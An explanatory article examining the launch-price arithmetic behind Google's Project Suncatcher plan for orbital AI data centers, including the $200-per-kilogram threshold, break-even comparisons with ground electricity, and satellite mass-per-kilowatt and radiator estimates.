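# Google's launch-cost arithmetic for space data centers

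## What Google estimated and what the 1,800 launches mean

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, that runs AI chips on its own solar power. Google is exploring the idea through Project Suncatcher. Such a data center could get almost constant sunlight, but every solar panel, chip and radiator has to be launched. The economics therefore depend in part on the launch price, which is what a customer pays for each kilogram delivered to orbit.

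How far might that price fall? Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, project that the price of reaching low Earth orbit (orbits below about 2,000 km) could drop under $200 per kilogram by about 2035. They attach a condition. Rockets would first have to carry some 370,000 more tonnes into space. That is about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, at 200 tonnes a flight, or 180 flights a year for a decade. (Dividing 370,000 by 200 gives 1,850, which the authors round down.)

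### What the number counts

SpaceX's prices have fallen as it gained experience, by roughly 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. If that pattern continues, the price would reach $200 per kilogram after SpaceX launches another 370,000 tonnes, which would take about 1,800 flights. The formula counts all mass equally, whether it is internet satellites or AI chips, and does not include the size of a data center.

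Launching one data center would take far fewer than 1,800 flights. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a recent Starlink internet satellite, the v2 mini, weighs 575 kg and generates about 28 kilowatts. At that ratio, a Starship carrying 200 tonnes of satellites would deliver a little under 10 megawatts of generating capacity. A one-gigawatt orbital data center would then take about 100 flights, and 1,800 flights would deliver more than 17 gigawatts. These figures are only a guide to scale, because a satellite full of AI chips may have quite a different ratio of mass to power.

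Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think SpaceX is unlikely to launch so much mass unless other companies' large constellations create the demand, and they name machine learning in space as one possible source. Orbital data centers could therefore make up some of the cargo on the 1,800 flights. This is a little awkward for the argument, because the early ones would have to launch at prices well above the $200 that is supposed to make them attractive.

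On the same curve, 104,000 tonnes (about 520 flights) would bring the price to roughly $300, which the authors still consider useful, so 1,800 flights is not a strict requirement. The authors are estimating what price the underlying economics could support, and they write that "we are not trying to predict the actual future price of launch".

### Where the estimate comes from

Google announced Suncatcher and released the preprint on 4 November 2025. In an accompanying post, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Beals (2025) gave the main result, a launch price below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. The methods section of the preprint's second version, released in June 2026, gives the figures of 370,000 tonnes and 1,800 flights.

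The 1,800-launch figure reached the news in October 2026. Fraga (2026), in *Google calcula 1.800 lançamentos da Starship para viabilizar data centers no espaço*, told Brazilian readers that Google calculates it will take 1,800 Starship launches to make data centers in space viable. A day later, Rahmoune (2026), in *Data centers dans l'espace*, told French readers that Starship must first make 1,800 takeoffs. Anyone who saw only the headlines could easily think that all 1,800 launches would carry parts of a data center. In the summary, Rahmoune comes closer to the real meaning by noting that Google needs SpaceX to gain a great deal of experience with Starship.

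Both articles appeared within about a day of the launch of Google's first prototype satellite, which probably explains their timing. They use the preprint's figure, so the estimate should be dated to the preprint. It does not include anything Google has learned from the satellite.

### The satellites and their orbit

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose using many modest-sized satellites instead of one enormous station. Each would carry solar panels, radiators and tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips Google designs for machine learning. A single large structure would need fewer connections between spacecraft, but robots or astronauts would have to assemble it in orbit, and the structure would add mass.

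Chips that work on one task exchange data constantly, so splitting the computer across satellites requires fast links between them. Google wants about 10 terabits per second on each link, at least a hundred times the speed of commercial laser links between satellites, which carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. It proposes flying the satellites close together, because a short link can carry far more data. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and over long distances the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance. In Google's worked example, 81 satellites fly within a kilometer of a central point at an altitude of 650 km, with neighbors roughly 100 to 200 meters apart. In a laboratory bench test, the team has sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short path through air.

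The cluster would fly in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a low orbit that passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night. The pull of Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At the right altitude and tilt, the plane turns once a year, keeping pace with Earth's path around the Sun, so the satellites stay above the day-night line and in sunlight almost all the time. They therefore need little battery capacity, which saves mass. A higher orbit could also offer near-constant sunlight, but it would cost more to reach and signals would take longer to travel.

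According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a panel in such an orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as a panel on the ground at mid-latitude. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1.361 kilowatts per square meter, or about 11,900 kilowatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year. An eighth of that is roughly 1,490 kilowatt-hours, a reasonable annual total for a site on the ground with nights, clouds and a low winter sun. The eightfold advantage does not by itself make orbital power cheap, because a data center on the ground can buy electricity from any source, not just solar panels.

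### The first prototype

Google's first test satellite launched on 1 October 2026. Google built it with Planet, a company that photographs Earth from space, and it flew on Transporter-18, a SpaceX mission shared by many customers (Beals, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, 2026). The refrigerator-sized satellite carries four TPUs and generates about one kilowatt at most. Only one of the four chips can run at a time, according to the Chinese technology report *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (新智元, 2026).

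According to the same report, engineers spent about three weeks switching on the subsystems and checking each in turn, then sent up a prompt asking for a haiku from the viewpoint of a TPU in orbit. Gemma 4, a Google language model already loaded on the satellite, wrote one, and the reply came down as the satellite passed over Svalbard. Some limericks and a report on the payload's condition followed. On 30 October Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called the haiku the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. The novelty is the chip, since Starcloud, an Nvidia-backed startup, had already run an earlier Gemma model in orbit on an Nvidia H100 in late 2025.

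In NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), Beals calls the satellite "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space. Google hopes to operate it for a year and plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them. So far, the chips have survived the launch and worked in short runs over a few weeks.

Those short runs affect the launch arithmetic. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it. NPR gave the limit as 15 minutes of computing at a time, and 新智元 later gave about 20. Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest components on board. If the panels supply a kilowatt around the clock but the cooling lets the chips use it only some of the time, the launch cost per kilowatt of solar power understates the launch cost per kilowatt of computing. A commercial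 satellite would need enough radiator to run its chips continuously, which would add to the mass launched.

### Launch price and launch cost

Google's $200 is a launch price, which differs from the launch cost, the amount the launch company itself spends to deliver each kilogram. News reports often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference can be large.

In the preprint, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that SpaceX's own cost could fall to about $60 per kilogram if it flies each part of a Starship ten times. The highest estimates they cite put SpaceX's margin at 75% of the price. Cost would then be the remaining quarter, so the customer would pay $60 ÷ 0.25, or $240 per kilogram. The paper gives both $60 and "under $250" for the same rocket because the first figure is SpaceX's cost and the second is the customer's price.

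Google would pay the launch price, while SpaceX has to cover only the cost of launching its own satellites. NPR reports that SpaceX expects to start deploying AI computing satellites as early as 2028. The same rocket could therefore make orbital computing affordable for SpaceX some years before it does so for anyone who has to buy launches.

For 2025 prices, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 per kilogram for Falcon 9, the partly reusable rocket that carries most of SpaceX's payloads. They took this figure from SpaceX's website and a press article, which they consulted that October. For the larger Falcon Heavy, they use its introductory price of about $1,800 per kilogram. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, cites the investment firm ARK Invest's lower estimate of SpaceX's launch cost, about $1,000 per kilogram. If ARK means SpaceX's own spending,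 a Falcon 9 price of $3,600 would imply a margin of about 72%, near the top of the preprint's range.

| Figure | Dollars per kilogram | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, 2025 | 3,600 | Price | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| Falcon Heavy, at introduction | about 1,800 | Price | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| SpaceX launches, 2026 estimate | about 1,000 | Cost, as reported | Quiroz-Gutierrez, from ARK Invest |
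| Starship, each part flown 10 times | about 60 | Projected cost | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| The same Starship at a 75% margin | under 250 | Projected price | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| Learning-curve projection for about 2035 | under 200 | Projected price | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |

Analysts usually calculate a price per kilogram by dividing the price of a whole flight by the most the rocket can lift, but few customers buy a whole flight and use all of that capacity. Satellites with folded panels and radiators may fill the space under the nose cone long before they reach the weight limit. The maximum payload also normally refers to an orbit that is easy to reach. A rocket bound for a near-polar orbit, such as the dawn-dusk one, gets no useful push from Earth's rotation and lifts less. A reusable booster also lifts less than an expendable one because it must save fuel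 for its landing, so dividing the price of a reusable flight by the payload of an expendable one gives too low a price per kilogram.

At $200 per kilogram, a full 200-tonne Starship would cost $40 million. If Google's satellites filled the payload bay but weighed only 100 tonnes, the flight would still cost $40 million, or $400 per kilogram. A customer with a single small satellite avoids paying for empty space by sharing a rocket, as Google did with its prototype, but it buys a slot on the operator's terms and cannot assume it will get the per-kilogram price of a full rocket.

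### From kilograms to kilowatts

A price per kilogram still cannot be set against the cost of a data center on Earth, whose operator buys electricity and has no reason to care what a kilowatt weighs. Google bridges the gap with a measure it calls the launched power price, the launch bill for one kilowatt of satellite power spread over the satellite's years of life:

launched power price = launch price × mass per kilowatt ÷ years of life

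The Starlink v2 mini has a mass of 575 kg and 28 kilowatts of power, or about 20.5 kg per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launching one kilowatt costs about $4,100, or about $820 a year over a five-year life. (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues get $810 because they round the power only at the end.) At the Falcon 9 price of $3,600 per kilogram, they get $14,700 a year. They compare these costs with what US data centers reportedly spend on electricity, about $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year.

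The launched power price also depends on a satellite's mass, power output and lifetime, so it can stay high even if launch prices fall. An older satellite design from the operator OneWeb weighs 150 kg and generates 0.8 kilowatts. With the same five-year life and $200-per-kilogram launch price, its launched power price is $7,500 per kilowatt per year, far above the range for electricity on Earth.

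The comparison is also narrower than Google's publicity suggests. Beals wrote in November 2025 that the cost of "launching and operating" a space-based data center could become comparable to energy costs on Earth, but the preprint's calculation covers only the launch, not the cost of building the satellites, the chips or any repairs. Google's head of data center energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, has put the cost of an orbital data center at as much as 100 times that of one on Earth, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*.

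## Why Google's threshold is $200 per kilogram

Google's $200 per kilogram is a round number that other people were already using. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put it into their formula for the launched power price rather than solving for the launch price at which orbit and Earth cost the same. The resulting yearly launch cost fell within the range that American data centers pay for electricity.

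The general press now treats $200 per kilogram as a requirement. Scientific American, for example, wrote that launch costs would need to fall below that figure by 2035 for space data centers to make sense. The formula gives a wide range of break-even launch prices, at which launching a kilowatt costs as much per year as buying one from the grid. For the satellite Google chose, that range is about $140 to $740 per kilogram.

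### A number already in use

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that SpaceX and others often cite $200 per kilogram as the price below which launch could stop being the limiting cost for ambitious space programs. Their paper gives three sources for this claim. Two of them, a 2011 article on ground-based launch systems and a 2017 conference paper on electric thrusters for small satellites, were published years before Starship first flew.

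The third is The Strategist's *The Starship revolution in space* (2024), a commentary published by an Australian defense think tank just after Starship's fifth test flight. It does contain the $200 figure, but as a forecast of what the rocket might cost. The commentary estimates that a fully reusable Starship would cost $10 million or less to fly, and takes this to imply a launch cost of $100 to $200 per kilogram. It makes no claim about what becomes worth doing at that price.

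Google's reference list credits this article to Virtus Solis, a company that wants to build solar power stations in space. The slip may be a clue to the source Google had in mind, because the founder of Virtus Solis really does use $200 as a threshold. John Bucknell, a former SpaceX engineer, argues that once launch costs fall below $200 per kilogram, solar power from space becomes cheaper than nuclear and fossil fuel plants on Earth, according to Ex Terra's *Is Space-Based Solar Power Ready for Prime Time?*

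Bucknell's threshold is for solar power satellites, which have to beam their energy down to a receiving station and compete with other power plants. Google's orbital data centers would use the energy where they collect it and send down only data. Because the two thresholds depend on different equipment and different competitors, any agreement between them is largely a coincidence.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. NASA (2024) found that, under a favorable combination of them, space solar power could compete with power from the ground at a launch price of $500 per kilogram, or $425 with a bulk discount. The $500 price is half of NASA's starting figure of $1,000, based on $100 million for a Starship carrying 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit. The favorable case also assumes that the hardware lasts 15 years, manufacturing costs fall steadily as factories build more of it, and servicing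 vehicles cost less. Electric propulsion moves the cargo from low orbit to geostationary orbit, some 36,000 km up. In NASA's original plan, Starships would have made the whole trip, refueling on the way, as Freethink's *NASA lays out the path to space-based solar power* explains.

NASA could accept a launch price more than twice Google's, in part because it assumed a satellite that lasts three times as long. A launch-price threshold means little without the specifications of the satellite it applies to.

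### How much power a Starlink satellite supplies

Google specifies its satellite through the other two terms of the launched power price, mass per kilowatt and years of life. In the main case it uses the Starlink v2 mini with a life of five years. SpaceX has published the mass of its lighter, optimized version, 575 kg, but not exact specifications for its power. Google estimates the power from the size of the solar panels, which outside analysts put at about 105 square meters, partly from measurements of how brightly the satellites shine in the night sky. Google assumes that the solar cells turn 22% of the sunlight (1.361 kilowatts per square meter) into electricity and that they cover 90% of the panel, with gaps taking up the rest:

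105 × 1.361 × 0.22 × 0.90 = 28.3 kilowatts

The satellite weighs 20.3 kg per kilowatt if its power isn't rounded. At $200 per kilogram, launching one kilowatt costs about $4,060. Spread over five years, that comes to Google's figure of $810 a year.

Google's Falcon 9 price of $3,600 per kilogram is a fair figure for current launches. The average cost of sending a kilogram to low Earth orbit in 2025 was $3,868, according to the University of Cambridge's *space cargo costs set to plummet*. An independent analysis, *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), divides SpaceX's advertised price of $69.75 million by the Falcon 9's maximum payload and gets about $3,170. With these numbers, the current launched power price would be $15,700 or $12,900 a year, instead of Google's $14,700. Even the lower figure is more than four times the highest electricity bill in Google's comparison.

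The 28-kilowatt figure is more questionable because it is the output of new panels directly facing the Sun, and most Starlink satellites regularly pass through Earth's shadow. Google assumes the satellite has full power all year, as if it flew in the dawn-dusk orbit where an orbital data center would go. That is reasonable for the purpose, but the $810 figure therefore applies to a hypothetical satellite with a Starlink's body in a different orbit.

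### Google's other satellites

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues repeat the calculation for an older Starlink and for satellites from two other operators, OneWeb and Iridium. The table adds mass per kilowatt, calculated from their figures.

| Satellite | Mass (kg) | Power (kW) | Mass per kilowatt (kg) | Life (years) | Yearly price per kW at $3,600/kg | Yearly price per kW at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
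| Starlink v2 mini | 575 | 28 | 20 | 5 | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 260 | 7 | 37 | 5 | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| OneWeb | 150 | 0.8 | 188 | 5 | $135,800 | $7,500 |
| Iridium | 860 | 2 | 430 | 12.5 | $124,600 | $6,900 |

OneWeb sets the top of the range because it supplies so little power for its mass. Iridium has more than twice OneWeb's mass per kilowatt, but Google assumes that it works for 12.5 years, which lowers its launched power price. With a five-year life, that price would be $17,200.

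These satellites relay phone calls and internet traffic, and their designers had no reason to maximize solar power per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute the spread at least partly to such differences in purpose. The range of $810 to $7,500 covers four communications satellites, none of which carries racks of AI chips or the radiators to cool them, so it isn't the margin of error for an orbital data center.

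Google treats the v2 mini as the best available stand-in because it belongs to the largest constellation in orbit. It is also the most favorable of the four satellites by a wide margin. If an orbital data center had the older Starlink's mass per kilowatt, launch at $200 per kilogram would cost 80% more per kilowatt.

### What a kilowatt costs on the ground

Google's figure for the ground, about $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year, takes two inputs: the price of electricity and the overhead of the building. The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE, the energy the whole facility consumes divided by the energy its computers consume. A PUE of 1.09 means that for every 100 kilowatt-hours the computers use, cooling and other equipment use another 9. A year has 8,760 hours, so

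yearly electricity bill per kilowatt = price per kilowatt-hour × 8,760 × PUE

At the low end, electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.09 give $573 per kilowatt per year. At the high end, 25 cents and a PUE of 1.4 give $3,066. Google rounds both figures down.

The two electricity prices come from *Data Center Rack Power Costs*, a blog post by Nlyte, which sells software for managing data centers. They are the March 2025 industrial rates for Iowa (6.15 cents) and Rhode Island (24.96 cents). Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports a PUE of 1.09 for Google's fleet over the past twelve months, which matches the low end of the range. It gives the industry average as 1.56, so even the 1.4 at the top of the range is better than average. A data center with the average PUE paying Rhode Island's rate would spend about $3,400.

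Few companies would build a huge AI data center where power costs 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, though, so the middle of the range matters more than its ends. US industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). EIA calculates this average by dividing what customers paid by the electricity they bought. With Google's PUE of 1.09, that comes to $920 per kilowatt per year.

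August is an expensive month, because air conditioning pushes up demand. In March 2026 the industrial price was 8.58 cents, and over the twelve months to March it averaged about 8.8 cents, going by the monthly figures in Protein Report's *Monthly U.S. industrial electricity price*. At that average, an efficient data center would spend about $840 per kilowatt per year. (Nlyte gives a national average of 10.63 cents for March 2025, when the monthly series has 8.26. Nlyte may have averaged the states without weighting them by how much power they use.)

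Current prices are near the bottom of Google's range. A data center on a commercial tariff would pay more, since EIA puts the commercial average at 14.47 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $1,380 per kilowatt per year at the same PUE. Prices also vary by state, averaging 8.91 cents in North Dakota and 29.02 cents in California across all customers, including households. Large data centers usually negotiate their own contracts, so these averages don't show what any particular company would pay.

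### Turning the formula around

With both sides in the same unit, one can drop the assumption of $200 and ask what launch price would make them equal:

break-even launch price = yearly electricity bill per kilowatt × years of life ÷ mass per kilowatt

For the Starlink v2 mini, the break-even launch price at the cheapest power in Google's range is $570 × 5 ÷ 20.3, or about $140 per kilogram. At the most expensive, it is about $740. In Google's comparison, a launch price of $200 per kilogram therefore makes orbit more expensive than power in Iowa but much less expensive than power in Rhode Island.

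At the average industrial electricity price, $840 per kilowatt per year, the break-even launch price is about $205 per kilogram, very close to Google's $200. Google's figure is a round number borrowed from other people's projects, but it is roughly the price at which launching a Starlink-like satellite costs as much per kilowatt per year as an efficient American data center pays for electricity at that rate. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not present it this way.

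The preprint's fallback case, $300 per kilogram, fits less well. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate a launched power price of about $1,200 per kilowatt per year, which they correctly note is still within the terrestrial range. To match it, a data center with a PUE of 1.09 would have to pay about 12.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many American customers pay that much, but the average industrial customer pays less.

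Everything so far keeps Google's satellite fixed. The next table changes it, with break-even launch prices rounded to the nearest $5.

| Satellite | Mass per kilowatt (kg) | Life (years) | Against $570 power | Against $840 power | Against $3,000 power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's case | 20.3 | 5 | $140 | $205 | $740 |
| Twice the mass | 40.6 | 5 | $70 | $105 | $370 |
| Half the life | 20.3 | 2.5 | $70 | $105 | $370 |
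| Twice the mass and half the life | 40.6 | 2.5 | $35 | $50 | $185 |
| Twice the life | 20.3 | 10 | $280 | $415 | $1,475 |

Doubling a satellite's mass would halve the break-even launch price, and so would halving its lifespan. Together, the two changes would cut it to a quarter, and $200 per kilogram would then be too expensive even when compared with Rhode Island's electricity prices.

A computing satellite could realistically have twice the mass per kilowatt that Google assumes. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates 34 to 59 kg for each kilowatt delivered to the chips, a range entirely above Google's figure.

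The satellites could also have a shorter useful life. Google assumes five years for a Starlink, but AI chips can become uncompetitive before they break. *The $200/kg Threshold* suggests replacing the computers every three to five years, much as many operators do on the ground. Operators on the ground can keep the building and power supply when they replace the chips. In orbit, the operator has to replace the panels and radiators too, unless someone finds a cheap way to swap the chips. With a three-year life, the break-even launch price against average industrial power falls to about $125 per kilogram.

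Google's calculation also leaves out interest, because it divides the launch cost by the satellite's years of life. A data center pays for electricity as it uses it, while a satellite operator pays for the launch before the satellite earns any revenue. If the operator borrows the $4,060 needed to launch a kilowatt and repays it over five years at 8% interest, the yearly cost is about $1,020 instead of $810. The launch price that breaks even with average industrial power then drops from $205 to about $165 per kilogram.

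Accounting for rising electricity prices, by contrast, would raise the threshold. Google compares a launch price for the mid-2030s with electricity prices from the mid-2020s. Industrial customers paid 7.3% more for electricity in August 2026 than a year earlier. If the price rose by half by 2035, after inflation, the $205 would become about $310. Nobody knows whether it will, but a company deciding in 2035 will care about that year's electricity price.

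### What the comparison leaves out

All of these break-even prices compare only the cost of launch with the cost of electricity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that their launch analysis "does not constitute a full economic analysis", and that a strict comparison would need more precise costs for the satellites. They aim to show a feasible path to launch prices low enough that they no longer rule the idea out.

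Google divides what an AI data center needs into power, infrastructure and chips, and compares only the cost of power. It leaves out chips because data centers in space and on Earth both have to buy them, and it leaves out buildings and other infrastructure because these are separate from power.

The argument about chips works if a chip does as much useful work in orbit as on the ground, but it may well do less. When a TPU fails on Earth, a technician replaces it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that this is impractical in space and that the simplest solution is to install spares from the start. *The $200/kg Threshold* cites an estimate by the property firm JLL that AI hardware and networking can cost as much as $25 million per megawatt, or $5,000 per kilowatt per year over five years. If an orbital data center needed 10% more chips than a terrestrial one, the extra chips would cost up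 to $500 per kilowatt per year, which is more than half of the $810 launch bill and is not included in the comparison.

Leaving out infrastructure could bias the comparison in either direction. Google's method doesn't count what an orbital data center saves by needing no land or grid connection. But an orbital data center does need a structure, a cooling system and communications equipment, which serve many of the same purposes as a building and have to survive a rocket launch. The omission is harmless only if infrastructure costs about the same in orbit as on the ground, and Google offers no evidence that it does.

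A more serious problem is that Google in effect compares part of the cost of power in space with the full price of electricity on Earth. The price on Earth covers power stations, fuel, transmission lines and the utility's profit. The launched power price covers carrying solar panels into orbit, but not buying the panels or the spacecraft that holds them.

Google's comparison leaves out the cost of the spacecraft hardware. *The $200/kg Threshold* allows $8 million per megawatt for everything on the spacecraft except the computers, which is its author's own estimate because nobody has built such a system. Spread over five years, that is $1,600 per kilowatt per year, about twice Google's launch bill at $200 per kilogram. The estimate covers cooling, structure and communications as well as power, so anyone who adds it to the orbital side should also add the cost of a building to the terrestrial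 side. Even so, it suggests that the omitted hardware would cost more than the launch.

The same analysis uses a reference design about twice as heavy per kilowatt as a Starlink v2 mini. At a launch price of $193 per kilogram, launching it would cost as much as building the spacecraft systems, and at higher prices launch would be the larger expense. On this view, $200 is roughly the price at which launch cost alone no longer decides whether orbital data centers are economical. That is close to what Google says about the number, and it is a much weaker claim than saying that orbit is cheaper.

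Turyshev puts launch and construction into one budget. He takes $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt as the cost of infrastructure on the ground and assumes that an orbital system weighs 40 kg per kilowatt. Dividing the cost by the weight gives a budget of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, before any spending on ground links or operations. If launch costs $200 per kilogram, as in Google's threshold, it takes 80% of the budget at the low end, and $50 to $800 per kilogram remains for building the satellite.

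Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* corrects the comparison another way, by comparing solar power in orbit with the best off-grid solar installations on Earth. It estimates that a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Google's figure of up to eight times is for an ordinary mid-latitude site. With arrays like Starlink's, orbital solar becomes the cheaper option once launch costs fall below about $250 per kilogram.

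This comparison gives some support for a threshold near $200, and it is better matched than Google's. But a data center that can get a grid connection does not have to run on off-grid solar, so Forethought's threshold matters most to a company that wants a lot of power and cannot get it from the grid at an acceptable price or soon enough.

Even with the hardware included, Google's comparison would count a kilowatt slightly differently on the ground and in orbit. On the ground, Google multiplies the electricity bill by PUE, so it counts all the electricity needed to deliver one kilowatt to the computers, overhead included. In orbit, it counts the panels' entire output, although the satellite needs some of that to run its own systems. If those systems took a tenth of the power, the launch bill for each kilowatt reaching the chips would rise from $810 to about $900.

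Panels also lose output as radiation damages them, so an operator who wants a full kilowatt in the last year has to launch more than a kilowatt of panels. Turyshev sizes his system for the end of its life, including power for the spacecraft's own systems, and needs about 5.6 square meters of panel for each kilowatt delivered to the computers. Google's figure for Starlink is 3.7 square meters per kilowatt. Some of the gap may come from different assumptions about the solar cells, but an operator following Turyshev's design would have to launch about 50% more panel area for every kilowatt that reaches a chip.

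## How much a computing satellite weighs per kilowatt

Extra solar panels are only one reason a computing satellite might weigh more per kilowatt than a Starlink. The launch cost per kilowatt is the mass per kilowatt times the launch price per kilogram, so halving either one saves the same amount. Halving the mass may be easier. If prices fall 20% each time the total mass launched doubles, that total has to grow almost ninefold to halve the price.

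Agüera y Arcas and colleagues take their figure of 20.3 kg per kilowatt from the Starlink v2 mini, which has small radiators. Van Berkel (2026) calculates in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that the satellite would need about 19 square meters of radiator, with both faces exposed, to shed 40 kilowatts of heat at 370 kelvin (97°C). In images of the satellite, the radiators look a third to half that size.

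Google's estimate of the v2 mini's power, equivalent to 270 watts per square meter of panel, may be too high. For the larger Starlink V3, Forethought uses 50.4 kilowatts from 257 square meters, or 196 watts per square meter. At that rate, a v2 mini would supply about 21 kilowatts and weigh 28 kg per kilowatt. Van Berkel assumes much more efficient panels but also a heavier v2 mini, at 800 kg, which brings the figure back to 20 kg per kilowatt.

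A better estimate for a computing satellite has to come from adding up its parts. (One kilogram per kilowatt equals one tonne per megawatt, so the numbers are the same in either unit.)

### Computers, solar panels and batteries

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, weighs about 1,580 kg and draws up to 142 kilowatts, according to Tim Harper's *The $200/kg Threshold*. That is 11.1 kg per kilowatt, more than half of Google's figure for an entire satellite. Harper expects an orbital version to omit the steel cabinet and air-handling equipment. For the computers, Harper allows 5 kg per kilowatt in the light design, 7 in the reference design and the full 11.1 in the heavy design.

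An older server, Nvidia's DGX H100, weighs about the same per kilowatt. It weighs 16.3 kg for each of its eight chips, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*, and draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which works out to about 13 kg per kilowatt.

Engineers rate solar arrays by specific power, the watts an array produces for each kilogram it weighs. Most of the spacecraft in a NASA survey cited by Harper had arrays near 30 watts per kilogram, and the best reached about 200. The panels for one kilowatt weigh 5 kg at 200 watts per kilogram but 33 kg at 30, more than Google allows for the whole satellite. Developers of roll-out arrays, which unroll in orbit, are aiming for 225 to 500 watts per kilogram.

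Those targets are for new panels, which lose output as they age. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells lose 8% of their output each year, leaving 66% after five years, and that the panels produce power 95% of the time. To guarantee a steady kilowatt at the end of five years, an operator therefore has to launch 1.6 kilowatts of new panels. That much capacity weighs 17.6 kg with an array like the Starlink V3's, which produces 91 watts per kilogram, or 8.4 kg with a stripped-down array that produces 189 watts per kilogram.

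Harper allows only 2.5 to 7 kg for the panels and the wiring that distributes their power, so even the heavy design has lighter panels than Forethought's optimistic case. This allowance is probably the weakest part of Harper's budget.

Longer-lasting cells would save some weight, but they would cost more than they saved on launch. Forethought puts radiation-hardened cells at $50 to $100 per watt, against $0.20 to $0.50 for silicon. At $200 per kilogram, launching all 17.6 kg of silicon panels costs about $3,500, and spending $50,000 on better cells would save only part of that. When launch is cheap, designers have more reason to use cheap, heavy hardware, so mass per kilowatt could rise as the launch price falls.

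Batteries add less weight because a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit spends little time in darkness. Harper allows 0.5 to 3 kg per kilowatt. As a rough check, supplying one kilowatt through a 20-minute eclipse takes a third of a kilowatt-hour, or about 2 kg of battery at 150 watt-hours per kilogram.

### Getting rid of the heat

Practically all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the satellite has to radiate away. The heat a radiator sheds is

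Q = εσA(T⁴ − Tsink⁴)

Here Q is the heat in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters and T is the radiator's temperature in kelvin. Tsink is the temperature of whatever the radiator faces, about 3 kelvin for deep space. The emissivity, ε, is the heat the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would radiate at the same temperature, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a slightly warmer radiator can be much smaller.

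Take a radiator at 350 kelvin (77°C) with an emissivity of 0.90. Each square meter emits

0.90 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 350⁴ = 766 watts

The 3-kelvin background of space is too cold to affect the answer. Harper then subtracts 35% for sunlight, heat from Earth, imperfect pointing and losses in the cooling loop, which leaves 498 watts per square meter. Shedding one megawatt takes about 2,010 square meters of radiator. At 4 kg per square meter for panels, pipes and supports, the radiator weighs 8 tonnes.

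| Radiator temperature | Ideal output (W/m²) | After 35% deduction (W/m²) | Area for 1 MW (m²) | Mass at 4 kg/m² (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 K (47°C) | 535 | 348 | 2,875 | 11.5 |
| 350 K (77°C) | 766 | 498 | 2,010 | 8.0 |

A radiator 30 degrees cooler needs 43% more area, so its size depends heavily on how hot the coolant can get. Modern AI chips slow down at about 83 to 85°C, and their coolant usually runs 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. Forethought concludes that the maximum useful coolant temperature is perhaps 40 to 60°C.

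Two of Harper's designs have radiators too hot for today's chips. The reference design's radiator is at 77°C, and the light design's is at 127°C, well above the temperature at which the chips would throttle. Heat does not flow from a cooler chip to a hotter radiator without a heat pump, which adds mass and uses power. Forethought considered heat pumps and judged that their drawbacks outweighed their benefits. Only the heavy design's radiator, at 47°C, is cool enough. That design also assumes sturdier radiators, at 5.2 kg per square meter, so its cooling weighs 15 tonnes per megawatt.

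Forethought is much more optimistic about the radiators themselves. It estimates that a white-painted carbon-fiber panel radiating from both faces could shed about 175 watts per kilogram at 20°C, including pipes and pumps, or 5.7 kg per kilowatt. A thinner panel at 40°C could shed about 360 watts per kilogram, or 2.8 kg per kilowatt. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, or 77 kg per kilowatt.

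Part of this improvement comes from running the radiators warmer, which is easy to believe. According to Forethought, the station's ammonia coolant leaves the radiators at about −40°C, and raising that to 20°C increases the heat shed per square meter by a factor of 2.5. To reach 175 watts per kilogram, the panels also have to weigh about a fifth as much per square meter.

The lighter construction also explains most of the gap between Forethought and Harper. Forethought's heavier panel weighs 3.6 kg per square meter with its plumbing and radiates from both sides, so each square meter of emitting surface weighs 1.8 kg. Harper allows 3.4 to 5.2 kg. (Forethought's formula also treats the infrared glow of Earth as if it were sunlight. White paint reflects sunlight well but absorbs infrared about as readily as it emits it, and correcting this reduces the output at 20°C by about 8%.)

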